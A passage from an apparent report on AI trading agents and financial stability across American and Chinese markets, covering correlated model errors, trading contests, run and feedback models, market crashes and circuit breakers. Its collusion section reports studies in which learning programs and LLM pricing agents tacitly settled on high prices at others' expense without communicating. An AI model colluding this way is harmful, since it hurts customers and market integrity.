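After training LLMs on largely the same public text, developers train them on examples of answers that people prefer. Begin and colleagues tested how much this later stage adds to shared errors. They used versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved before and after a step that trains the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The step seems to push a model towards one favoured answer where its answers used to vary. But the experiment compared copies of the same model, so it doesn't show whether preference training makes rival companies' models favour the same answer. Ross and colleagues suggest that this may happen and leave the cause for later research.

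There is some evidence that models from different developers write similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, an American model, and 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max, another Chinese model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or contamination from AI-generated text may explain the similarity, but developers keep the details of training secret.

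*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that high similarity scores are too easy to reach, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the threshold in the original study. The original answers passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some effect remained, but nobody can tell how unusual it is without a comparison to human answers. Similar wording is also weak evidence about trading, since two agents can explain themselves in the same phrases and place opposite orders.

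Distillation is a more direct way for one model to resemble another. A developer trains a model to reproduce a stronger model's answers, which can pass on the stronger model's mistakes along with its knowledge. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that the web pages they trained on would have included AI-generated text. Also in January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model, so an American model can carry Chinese training too.

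It is unclear how much distillation adds to shared trading errors. A good test would be whether a distilled model shares more errors with its teacher than with other models of the same ability. The answer would probably depend on what the developer copied. A model that learned to solve mathematics problems from another model's answers would not necessarily pick up that model's tendency to sell on bad news.

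### What the live contests can and cannot show

The October 2025 Alpha Arena contest suggests that American and Chinese models are not nearly interchangeable. Six models traded cryptocurrency on one exchange, and they traded differently despite having the same prompt. Nof1, which ran the contest, gave them all fresh market data every two or three minutes, but no news. Claude hardly ever bet on a falling price, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so much more often. Qwen's positions were often several times the size of GPT-5's. These differences don't follow national lines, since Claude differed from the three other American models.

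Nof1 also found a shared mistake while preparing the contest. Its early prompts listed market data from newest to oldest and told the models so. Several models still read the data from oldest to newest, which makes a rising price look like a falling one. Nof1 fixed the problem by reversing the list. A firm that missed the mistake could have had several models betting the wrong way for the same reason, and adding a model from a second developer might not have helped. Nof1 doesn't name the models, so they may not have included both American and Chinese ones.

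Nof1 later held four two-week contests in US technology shares, giving each of eight models $10,000 per contest. ThinkAdvisor (2026), in a report from Bloomberg, says that the models lost about a third of the money overall and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. In one contest, Grok made 158 trades while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Most of the models lost money, but in different ways. High fees and frequent trading can cause heavy losses for two agents even if they never buy the same share.

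In the 2026 Hong Kong currency contest between six Chinese and four American models, a model's country was a poor guide to its performance. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, reports that the Chinese models Kimi, Seed and Qwen were among the top earners, while Claude and the Chinese models MiniMax and DeepSeek made substantial losses. GPT and the Chinese model GLM roughly broke even.

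None of these contests measures the risk of a correlated failure, for several reasons:

- **Returns hide agreement.** Suppose one agent buys bitcoin with its own money and another borrows to buy ten times as much. A 5% fall costs the first 5% of its money and the second about half. Their results look completely different, although both made the same bet and might sell on the same news.
- **The stakes were tiny.** None of the accounts was large enough for one agent's selling to trigger another's.
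- **Luck had a large role.** Nof1 found that both the rankings and the correlations between models changed from one run to the next.
- **Crises are rare.** A few weeks of trading may not include one.

The contests also guaranteed diversity by giving each model one account, which real platforms don't have to do. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency market in which 3,505 accounts traded users' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. All of them ran the same Qwen model, on a network set up by the American company Coinbase. If the 0.68 that Begin and colleagues measured between copies applied here, the accounts would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. It may well not apply, because the accounts were trading tokens rather than answering quiz questions, and users could have steered them differently. Using one supplier for a whole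 platform could still matter more than the similarities between rival suppliers.

### Selling together without making a mistake

Ross and colleagues treat shared errors as the danger, but *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) describes a crisis in which every agent may be reasoning correctly. In its game-theoretic model, each investor chooses to stay or to "run", meaning sell or withdraw money. The financial system has a resilience *θ*, the share of investors that can run before a crisis begins. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis. Running pays nothing either way.

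An investor who is unsure whether to run must guess how many others will. In the model, an investor on the borderline treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then *θ*, so the expected gain from staying is *bθ* − *c*. This is zero when:

*θ* = *c*/*b*

Running is the better choice when the share of investors a system can lose and still survive is below a threshold. If staying costs 1 and pays 2, the threshold is 0.5, or 50%. A system that could survive losing 40% of its investors would therefore still collapse, because each investor expects too many others to leave.

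AI gives agents better information about how strong the financial system is. This doesn't change how weak the system must be before they run, but it makes their behaviour near that threshold more abrupt. If the system is strong enough, agents can see that and fewer of them sell unnecessarily, but if it is too weak, they all see that too and all of them run. Shared information also makes it easier for agents to move together, so the same conditions can lead to calm or panic depending on what each agent expects the others to do.

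Speed moves the threshold itself. Suppose a person who tries to run succeeds with probability *p*, while an AI agent always gets out in time. If AI agents make up a share *μ* of investors, the threshold becomes:

*θ* = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*]

With *c*/*b* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 when all the investors are human, 0.4 when half are AI agents and 0.5 when all are AI agents. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would be safe with only human investors but would collapse if AI agents made up half the market, even if nothing else changed.

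Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises faster and more severe. They also expect it to be least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from those in the training data. Much depends on how well prepared the authorities are. Agents have less reason to run if a central bank has promised to step in automatically once prices fall by a set amount, while a central bank that needs days to decide may act too late.

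The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate *b*, *c* or *p* for any real market. It also assumes that agents skilfully pursue their own interests, which fits poorly with the AI models in the contest that traded too often and lost a third of their money. Its main argument against relying on diversity is still strong. Agents from different developers, with quite different designs, could all run because each correctly expects the others to, and buying models from both countries would not prevent that.

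### Collusion without communication

Programs can also learn to cooperate at other people's expense. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market and adjusted them according to their profits. The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. They needed only to see the prices to do this, and they exchanged no messages and had no instructions to cooperate.

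Later work extended the result to trading and to LLMs. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that learning programs in a simulated financial market traded less aggressively on their information, which kept their joint profits high and made prices less informative. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on LLMs also settled on high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

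Unlike a shared mistake, collusion of this kind is profitable for the programs. It would not cause a flash crash by itself, though it makes prices less informative for everyone else. An American and a Chinese program could in principle learn to collude without any contact between their owners, so investigators in either country would find no messages. This remains conjecture. Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds against the same opponent to learn their strategy, while a busy exchange has many traders who come and go.

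## How a shock passes between American and Chinese markets

A market fall in New York usually reaches Shanghai through prices, because few traders can move money freely between the two cities. Several other markets connect them, each with its own rules on who may trade.

### The channels

| Channel | American traders | Mainland Chinese traders | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainland shares | Through Stock Connect, a licence or a swap | Freely | Asian daytime |
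| Hong Kong shares | Freely | Mainly through Stock Connect | Asian daytime |
| Chinese companies' shares in New York | Freely | With an official quota | American daytime |
| Share index futures outside the mainland | Mostly freely | With an official quota | Most of the day and night on weekdays |
| Offshore yuan | Freely | Mainly banks and companies | Day and night on weekdays |
| Commodity futures | At home, and some Chinese contracts | At home, and abroad with approval | Overlapping sessions |
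| Cryptocurrency | Depends on the exchange | Banned on the mainland | Always |

Stock Connect is the main route for foreign money into mainland shares. HKEX, which operates the Hong Kong exchange, reports in *Market Turnover* that international investors held about 2.6 trillion yuan of mainland shares through the link at the end of 2025, or 71% of all their mainland shares. On 25 November 2026, their trades through Stock Connect came to 219.6 billion yuan, or 15.87% of mainland turnover, according to 金融界's *11月25日北向资金追踪* (2026). As with the Shanghai figures, double counting may inflate that percentage.

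In the other direction, mainland institutions can buy Hong Kong shares through the link, as can individuals with at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts, according to the broker Emperor Capital. By mid-afternoon on 26 November 2026, mainland investors had sold HK$15 billion more of Hong Kong shares than they had bought that day (每日经济新闻's *南向资金净卖出额达150亿港元* (2026)).

Stock Connect's daily quotas limit only net buying. For the Shanghai link, China Daily gives caps of 52 billion yuan on purchases from abroad and 42 billion on mainland purchases in Hong Kong. *Shanghai / Shenzhen A Shares*, from the broker Bright Smart Securities, notes that investors can always sell, whatever remains of the quota. The quotas therefore do not slow a wave of selling, and in principle they could stop the buyers who would end it.

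Chinese companies' New York shares carry shocks in both directions between the American and Chinese markets. *Asynchronous ADRs* (2016) examined 15 foreign companies' shares in New York, several of them Chinese. For 14 of the 15, returns during New York hours were more closely correlated with the American market than overnight returns were. The study attributes this to American sentiment driving the price during New York hours and the home market driving it overnight.

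Exchange-traded funds work in a similar way. An American fund that holds Hong Kong shares keeps trading after Hong Kong closes, so its price reflects where traders expect those shares to open. Some Shanghai funds track American indexes, but under China's capital controls their managers need an official quota to buy more American shares. When the quota runs out, a fund can trade well above the value of its holdings because nobody can create new units to close the gap.

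Futures trade for longer hours than shares. The E-mini trades for about 23 hours a day on weekdays, and futures on mainland Chinese shares trade in Singapore through most of the New York session. A program can therefore in effect sell Chinese shares while the Shanghai exchange is closed.

The yuan has two prices. On the mainland, the central bank keeps it within 2% of a daily midpoint, while the offshore yuan, which trades in Hong Kong, London and elsewhere, has no formal limit on how far it can move. Capital controls can keep the two prices apart in a crisis, but traders everywhere can see the offshore price and act on it.

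Commodities connect the two countries' regulated exchanges while both are open. Shanghai's evening session for copper futures overlaps with the morning in New York, so programs in each country can react to prices in the other within seconds, without needing an account there.

### Feedback between two markets

The one-market feedback formula needs one more number to cover two markets. The cross gain, *b*, is the further fall in one market that programs cause by reacting to a fall of one unit in the other. Suppose both markets have the same *a* and the same *b*, and news takes *s* off the first market only. The total falls, *x* in the first market and *y* in the second, are then:

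*x* = *s* + *ax* + *by*

*y* = *ay* + *bx*

Solving the two equations gives:

*x* = (1 − *a*)*s*/[(1 − *a*)² − *b*²]

*y* = *bs*/[(1 − *a*)² − *b*²]

Take *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and a 1% shock. In the first round of reactions, the first market falls another 0.6% and the second falls 0.3%. In the next round, the first falls 0.45% (0.6 × 0.6 from its own fall, plus 0.3 × 0.3 from the other's) and the second falls 0.36%. The two markets' falls add up to 1 at the start, then 0.9, then 0.81, and each later round is nine-tenths of the one before. Here is where the falls end:

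| Shock | Markets not linked (*b* = 0) | Markets linked (*b* = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to one market | 2.5% there, none in the other | 5.7% there, 4.3% in the other |
| 1% to both markets | 2.5% in each | 10% in each |

If a shock of size *s* hits both markets, each eventually moves by *s*/(1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* is the strength of a market's feedback on itself and *b* is the strength of the feedback from the other market. The pair is therefore stable only if *a* + *b* stays below 1. With *a* at 0.6, each market is stable alone, but the pair becomes unstable once *b* reaches 0.4. A regulator that studied only its own market would miss this risk.

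The two cross gains can differ. If American falls affect China by *b*₁ and Chinese falls affect America by *b*₂, and both markets still have the same *a* below 1, the stability condition becomes *b*₁*b*₂ < (1 − *a*)². Suppose *b*₁ is 0.5 and *b*₂ is 0.1. A 1% American shock ends as a fall of 3.6% in America and 4.5% in China, so China falls further even though the shock began in America. A 1% Chinese shock ends as a fall of 3.6% in China and only 0.9% in America. If only one market affected the other, the link could not make the pair unstable, however strong it was.

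All these gains are illustrative, and nobody has measured *a* or *b* for the American and Chinese share markets. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee use a more general threshold of the same kind for groups of AI agents whose actions trigger one another. Nagaraj and Lee say that their numbers are also illustrative and that fitting them to real data is still an open problem.

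The formula also ignores time. One round of reactions can take half a day between New York and Shanghai shares, but less than a second between two crypto exchanges. The formula gives the same total for both pairs, even though people have time to intervene only in the slower one.

### The DeepSeek share fall of January 2025

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history (MNI's *EQUITIES*). R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had released a week earlier, triggered the fall. It cost $0.55 per million input tokens (pieces of text), compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Investors reasoned that if good AI could be this cheap, the world might need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

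This sell-off was too slow to be a flash crash. Nvidia lost nearly $300 billion in market value in premarket trading, according to MNI's *US MARKETS ANALYSIS*. Nasdaq futures were down more than 5% at one point that morning (Action Forex's *Sunset Market Commentary*), but the Nasdaq 100 closed only about 3% lower. Nvidia rose about 8% on Tuesday, recovering nearly half of its loss, according to Data Center Dynamics.

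The pattern of losses also suggests that investors were reassessing the value of particular companies. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that after R1's release an index of chip shares fell 9.1%, while Meta rose 1.9% and Alibaba 2.9%. Taboga, of the Bank of Italy, compares this with July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 at a price close to those of its leading rivals. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, but in July Nvidia lost only 4.6%, and the heaviest losses were at two other Chinese AI developers, Zhipu (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). Programs that sold technology shares indiscriminately would not produce such different patterns of losses. Other news also moved prices in both periods, though, and Taboga does not claim that either release caused the falls.

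Automatic selling by leveraged funds added to Nvidia's fall. For every $1 billion in a fund designed to deliver twice Nvidia's daily return, a 17% drop meant selling about $340 million of exposure. Bloomberg (2025) reported that one London product designed to deliver three times Nvidia's return lost 52% that day. But these funds usually adjust their holdings near the end of the day, so their selling can't explain the $300 billion lost before the market opened.

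In the wider market, hedging probably reduced the fall. *Why vol markets shrugged off Nvidia rout*, from Risk.net, credits the "long gamma" position of options dealers, among other things. Dealers in this position hedge by buying as prices fall and selling as they rise, which lowers *a*. Without trading records, it is impossible to tell how much of Nvidia's own 17% fall was amplification, but a reassessment of value explains the timing and pattern better than amplification does.

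DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quant hedge fund in Hangzhou, but it moved American share prices by releasing a product. There is no public evidence that High-Flyer's trading programs played any part.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Automated selling had a much more direct role on Friday 10 October 2025. At 4:50 p.m. in New York, President Trump announced new measures in the trade war with China, including an additional 100% tariff, according to White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. Share markets in New York had closed, and in Beijing it was before dawn on Saturday. Crypto exchanges are always open, so the shock reached them first.

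Bitcoin fell more than 12%, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025), and several smaller coins lost more than half their value. Bloomberg's *Crypto's Record Selloff Sparks Intrigue Over Who Got Wiped Out* (2025) reports that a record $19 billion of bets were wiped out, partly because there were few buyers at that hour.

Many of the bets were perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader who deposits $1,000 can hold a $10,000 position, so a fall of about 10% wipes out the deposit. The exchange runs software called a liquidation engine, which closes a position once the deposit behind it gets too small, so that the exchange isn't left with the loss. The engine acts at once, without giving the trader some time to find cash as a broker's margin call would.

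Cointelegraph describes how this works on Hyperliquid. The engine first tries to close the position in the order book. If it can't, a vault, a pool of money set aside for this purpose, takes over the position. If the vault can't absorb it either, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, closing winning traders' positions and using some of their profits to cover the losers' debts. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, calls this a last resort. On 10 October, Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions by auto-deleveraging in five minutes (*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026)).

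Hyperliquid publishes every forced trade, so researchers can measure its feedback gain. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, calculated it the same way as *a* but counted only forced sales. It was between 0.1 and 0.2 during the crash, far below 1. Forced sales totaled $644 million in the first half-hour, and the total grew to only $733 million over about the next 15 hours.

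One reason is that most of the forced selling never reached the order book. In the worst minute, 5:19 p.m. New York time, Hyperliquid had to close $641 million of positions, and its vault took $576 million of them. Garcia Seuma expects a higher gain on exchanges without such a vault.

The low figure offers limited reassurance because it covers one exchange and leaves out traders who sold by choice. Falls on other exchanges count as outside shocks, even if sales on Hyperliquid helped cause them. Suppose ten exchanges each have an *a* of 0.15, and a fall on one affects each of the others with a *b* of 0.05. The combined gain is 0.15 + 9 × 0.05, or 0.6, so a shock that hits all ten grows to two and a half times its original size. Garcia Seuma leaves measuring the effect across exchanges to later work.

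Auto-deleveraging can itself carry the shock to other exchanges. A trader may own bitcoin on one exchange and bet against it on another, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If the second exchange closes the winning bet, the trader is no longer protected against a fall in bitcoin's price and may sell the bitcoin. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns that traders can lose profitable positions this way, and criticises liquidations that relied on a single source for prices. An exchange that values deposits at its own distorted price can liquidate customers whose deposits are worth far more everywhere else. Fortune (2025) reported that the digital dollar USDe briefly fell to 65 cents on Binance, though its developer said the problem was confined to that exchange.

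The October crash combined a dispute between the United States and China with automated selling, but it was not a case of American and Chinese AI systems triggering each other. Liquidation engines follow fixed rules and don't require AI. The traders' nationalities are also unknown. At the time, Binance's main exchange and Hyperliquid officially excluded customers in the United States, and China bans cryptocurrency trading on the mainland.

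### What studies of spillovers measure

*Global Financial Spillovers of Chinese Macroeconomic Surprises* (Gutierrez, Turen and Vicondoa, 2026) found that Chinese economic news moves prices abroad within the hour. It compared official Chinese figures from 2006 to 2024 with forecasts, and measured prices from 30 minutes before each release to 30 minutes after. When industrial production beat expectations by a typical amount (one standard deviation), Chinese shares rose 0.26% and shares in the Asia-Pacific region rose 0.08%. Copper, oil and long-term US Treasury yields also rose. Markets that were closed at the time of the release opened 0.12% higher on average.

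These effects are real but small, and American shocks matter more. Lodge, Manu and Van Robays, of the European Central Bank, found that American or global shocks can move the world's share prices up to three times as much as Chinese ones, although the Chinese effect was larger for some commodities. They also warn that simple models overestimate China's influence because they include moves that had global causes. For China's reopening after the pandemic, a model that did not separate out those causes would have doubled the estimated effect on global shares.

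If programs react in the same lopsided way, the cross gain is larger from America to China than from China to America. Lodge and colleagues also found that Chinese shocks spread more strongly when markets were already volatile. An estimate of *b* from calm days could therefore be too low for a crisis, just as *a* can rise when market makers leave.

None of this work identifies automated trading as the cause. Gutierrez and colleagues attribute their results to investors' appetite for risk and expectations of Chinese growth. A person who reads the production figures and buys copper ten minutes later would produce the same result as a program that does it in a millisecond. To tell the two apart, researchers would need records from both countries showing which accounts were automated and when each traded, like the CME records that Kirilenko and colleagues used for the 2010 crash. No published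 study has had such records for both countries.

### Separation as a firebreak

Many people think China's capital controls keep trouble from spreading between the American and Chinese markets. An IMF staff note describes the usual view that financial spillovers from China are "small, if not nonexistent", partly because of those controls.

Recent events give this some support. The losses of the Chinese quant funds in February 2024 stayed mostly in the shares of small mainland companies and did not spread to American shares. After the DeepSeek fall, the Japanese chip-equipment maker Advantest lost 11% on the Tuesday, but mainland China's markets had closed for the Lunar New Year and Hong Kong's was on short hours (Free Malaysia Today's *US futures steady after DeepSeek selloff, dollar higher* (2025)), so mainland programs could not add to the selling at home. In October 2025 a weekend separated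 the tariff threat from the next session in Shanghai, and Trump softened his tone before that session began.

However, it is a matter of luck whether a shock coincides with a holiday or weekend, and the controls block money more effectively than information. The IMF staff themselves found clear effects on currencies and shares, above all in countries that trade heavily with China. On 24 August 2015, when China restricted foreign investors much more tightly than it does today, the Shanghai Composite fell 8.5% and the S&P 500 fell 3.9% later the same day. This could happen without Shanghai funds selling any American shares.

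Separation also only partly protects against a shock that hits both markets at once. Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing a network of AI agents into segments can limit contagion but does not remove the risk from a model that all the agents share. In the two-market example, when a 1% shock hits both markets, cutting the link reduces the damage in each from 10% to 2.5%. The remaining 2.5% is the original shock plus whatever each market's own programs add. If American and Chinese agents sold on the same false headline, capital controls would not stop either group.

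Cutting links can even make a single market more fragile, because the links also bring in buyers. Menkveld attributes the 2010 crash to firms no longer connecting a large seller to buyers in other markets. Suppose separation lowers *b* from 0.3 to 0 but drives away enough foreign buyers to raise *a* from 0.6 to 0.9. A 1% shock to one market then doesn't spread to the other, but it ends as a 10% fall in the first, compared with 5.7% when the two were linked.

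## Trading halts, price limits and kill switches

Capital controls partly separate the American and Chinese markets at all times, while a trading halt stops a single market only briefly. Both countries also have safeguards that act earlier, on a single order or share. These work the same way whether the order came from a person, a simple program or an LLM trading agent.

### The American brakes

An order for American shares first goes through checks at the broker. The SEC required these checks in Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), brokers must block orders that look like mistakes or exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule covers a broker's own trades as well as its customers'. If a broker allows a fund to buy $50 million of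 shares a day and the fund's program has already bought $45 million, the broker's system should block an order for another $10 million.

Some brokers still fail to set reasonable order limits and capital thresholds. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, lists this failure among the inspection findings on its page about the *Market Access Rule*.

The exchange checks the order against a price band. For large companies' shares, the band usually runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price of the previous five minutes. It is wider for smaller companies, for very cheap shares and near the close. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can sell it below $95. If the cheapest offer drops to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, every American exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. Such a band would have prevented Accenture's shares from falling from $40 to one cent in three minutes,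 as they did in May 2010. But the band moves with the average, so a share can still lose much more than 5% in a day if it falls gradually.

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. The American market-wide breaker compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day. A 7% fall stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20% threshold applies. The CME stops its share index futures at the same time so that traders can't move to futures instead.

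The price bands and the market-wide breaker were designed for the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Neither was in force when Nvidia lost nearly $300 billion in market value before the market opened one day in January 2025. Index futures have their own overnight limits.

### Knight Capital and Everbright

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost control of a program for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to a software update that a technician copied to only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server.

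Power Peg split a large order into small ones and was meant to stop when the large order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg. As a result, when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it sent small orders without stopping.

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of other shares, which it had sold without owning them. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) says the loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy.

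Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the program that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the program within about a second. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped it in under a minute and a half.

Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and staff tried to repair the program while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers as well. A kill switch, which cancels a program's orders or shuts the program down, would have let them stop the trading before looking for the cause.

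The error at Everbright Securities in Shanghai on 16 August 2013 was much faster. A trader wanted to resend orders for 24 shares. Peking University's *光大乌龙指:人错还是程序错?* explains that a programming error turned this into an order for 24 baskets of shares, worth about 1 billion yuan each. According to Everbright's own report, reproduced in a Northwest Normal University teaching case, the program generated 26,082 unintended orders in two seconds. The software did not enforce the trader's daily limit of 80 million yuan for this type of order. The orders came to 23.4 billion yuan, nearly 300 times the limit, and 7.27 billion yuan of them went through.

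The Shanghai Composite rose almost 6% within about two minutes, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16*. The trader noticed the problem at 11:07, as the exchange was calling to ask about it, and began cancelling orders. Everbright had to cut the power to stop the trading, according to the title of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013).

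Everbright still held the shares after it stopped the program. To protect itself against a fall in their price, it sold 7,130 index futures contracts that day, along with funds worth about 1.9 billion yuan. It began selling before it announced the error at 2:19 p.m., while other investors were still guessing that there was good news. CNN's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) reports that China's securities regulator ruled this was insider trading. The fine and confiscated profit totaled 523 million yuan, or about €64 million. The Irish Times' *IT glitch causes dark days at Everbright* put the initial trading loss at €24 million.

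The exchange's computers accepted the orders because each one individually met the rules on price and size. The exchange explained that it checks whether sellers own their shares but leaves brokers and banks to check whether buyers have the money. Everbright was trading for itself, so it was in effect responsible for checking its own funds.

A person with a kill switch could have prevented most of Knight's losses. At Everbright, all the orders had gone out before anyone could have reached a switch, so only an automatic limit would have been fast enough.

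Neither tool is much help against a correlated failure, because brokers check each customer separately. Suppose 400 agents, each with a limit of $10 million, read the same false headline and each sell $5 million of one company's shares. Every order passes, and the agents together sell $2 billion. A price band or a market-wide halt can slow the selling because it responds to the price, regardless of who is selling. Studies of LLM trading agents often leave out the details needed to judge how an agent would perform under such rules. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of 80 tested systems came with a description of how they executed orders.

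### China's price limits and program-trading rules

Mainland China relies mainly on daily price limits. Most shares on the main boards cannot trade more than 10% above or below the previous day's close. The limit is 20% on Shanghai's STAR Market and Shenzhen's ChiNext, which list many technology companies. Unlike the American band, the limit stays fixed all day. Trading can continue at the limit price, but sellers of a share that has fallen 10% may find no buyers until the next day.

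The limits helped contain Everbright's error. NAFMII (2013), a Chinese industry association, noted that several heavily weighted shares reached their 10% maximum, which capped what Everbright could pay for them. Investors also can't sell mainland shares on the day they buy them, so programs can't pass the same shares back and forth within seconds, as high-frequency traders did with futures contracts in 2010.

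Since then, China has added rules for trading programs themselves. Yang dates the securities regulator's rules to 8 October 2024 and the exchanges' more detailed ones to 7 July 2025. Traders must report their programs before using them. An account counts as high-frequency if it sends more than 300 orders and cancellations in a second or more than 20,000 in a day, according to Global Times' *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading to protect interests* (2025). Mainland exchanges trade for about four hours a day, so an account can reach the daily threshold by averaging only 1.4 orders and cancellations a second.

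Everbright's 26,082 orders would have exceeded both thresholds. Crossing a threshold brings closer supervision and more paperwork, but it does not stop the trading program.

AIMA's *Evolvement of programme trading regulation in China* explains that regulators also intend the rules to cover foreign money, including licensed foreign investors, Stock Connect and swaps. The law firm JunHe says the reporting rules for orders from Hong Kong are broadly the same as the domestic ones. Chambers' *Program Trading Reporting by Stock Connect Investors* lists several tests for who must report, including whether an investor sends ten or more orders or cancellations within a second at least ten times in a day.

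Under the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's guidelines (2025), a fund reports to its Hong Kong broker, which must review the report before the fund's program can start trading. High-frequency traders must also report where their servers are, how they tested the system and what they will do if it fails. If a fund still refuses to report after a warning, the broker must reject its program orders.

The reports include the name, version and developer of the trading software. An exchange could use this to spot when many accounts depend on one product and so might fail together. But the list of reported details doesn't include AI models, so two differently named products built on the same LLM might look unrelated. Traders also have until early the following month to report a major change, so the exchange's information can be several weeks old.

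In an emergency, the Shenzhen exchange would have to contact an American fund through the Hong Kong exchange and the fund's broker. That may be quick enough when many funds sell the same holdings over several days, but it would be too slow for an error like Everbright's.

China was still tightening these rules in late 2026. In June the securities regulator's chairman, Wu Qing, promised to refine them and to prevent firms from abusing technological advantages (Xinhua, *China's securities regulator pledges to refine program trading, boost top-tier institutions*, 2026). After a sharp sell-off in July, the regulator announced measures to bring more long-term money into the market (Wu, *Securities watchdog to channel medium- and long-term capital into China markets*, 2026). On 12 October four futures exchanges proposed penalties for breaking the program-trading rules, including bans of up to 12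 months on opening new positions (Securities Times, *剑指程序化交易！*, 2026). The futures rules also apply to overseas firms that trade on Chinese futures exchanges (Chambers, *CSRC Released the Provisions on Futures Program Trading*).

### China's four-day circuit breaker

In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker and suspended it after four trading days. It had much tighter thresholds than the American one:

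| | United States | China, January 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index | S&P 500 | CSI 300 |
| 15-minute halt | Fall of 7%, and again at 13% | Rise or fall of 5% |
| Close for the day | Fall of 20% | Rise or fall of 7%, or of 5% late in the day |

On 4 January, the first day, the CSI 300 fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m. Trading stopped for 15 minutes, and about six minutes after it resumed, the loss reached the 7% threshold. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the loss reached 7% about two minutes after the halt ended. Excluding the halt, trading that day lasted less than 15 minutes.

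The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. It said the breaker was not the main cause of the falls but had a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it closer.

Suppose an index ended the previous day at 100 and trading will close for the day if it falls to 93. A fund that needs cash expects to sell at 94.5 if the market stays open, and being locked in overnight would cost it the equivalent of 2 points. If the fund puts the chance of a closure at 25%, waiting is worth 94.5 − 0.25 × 2, or 94, so it should accept any price above 94 now. If other funds' selling raises the chance to 50%, it should accept anything above 93.5. Each sale makes a closure more likely and gives the next fund a stronger reason to sell, so the feedback gain rises as the threshold gets closer.

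Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalized this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In his model, traders who fear a halt trade earlier, which can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, extends the argument to investors who have borrowed to buy shares. These investors can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they cut them beforehand, which leaves more pessimistic investors to set the price.

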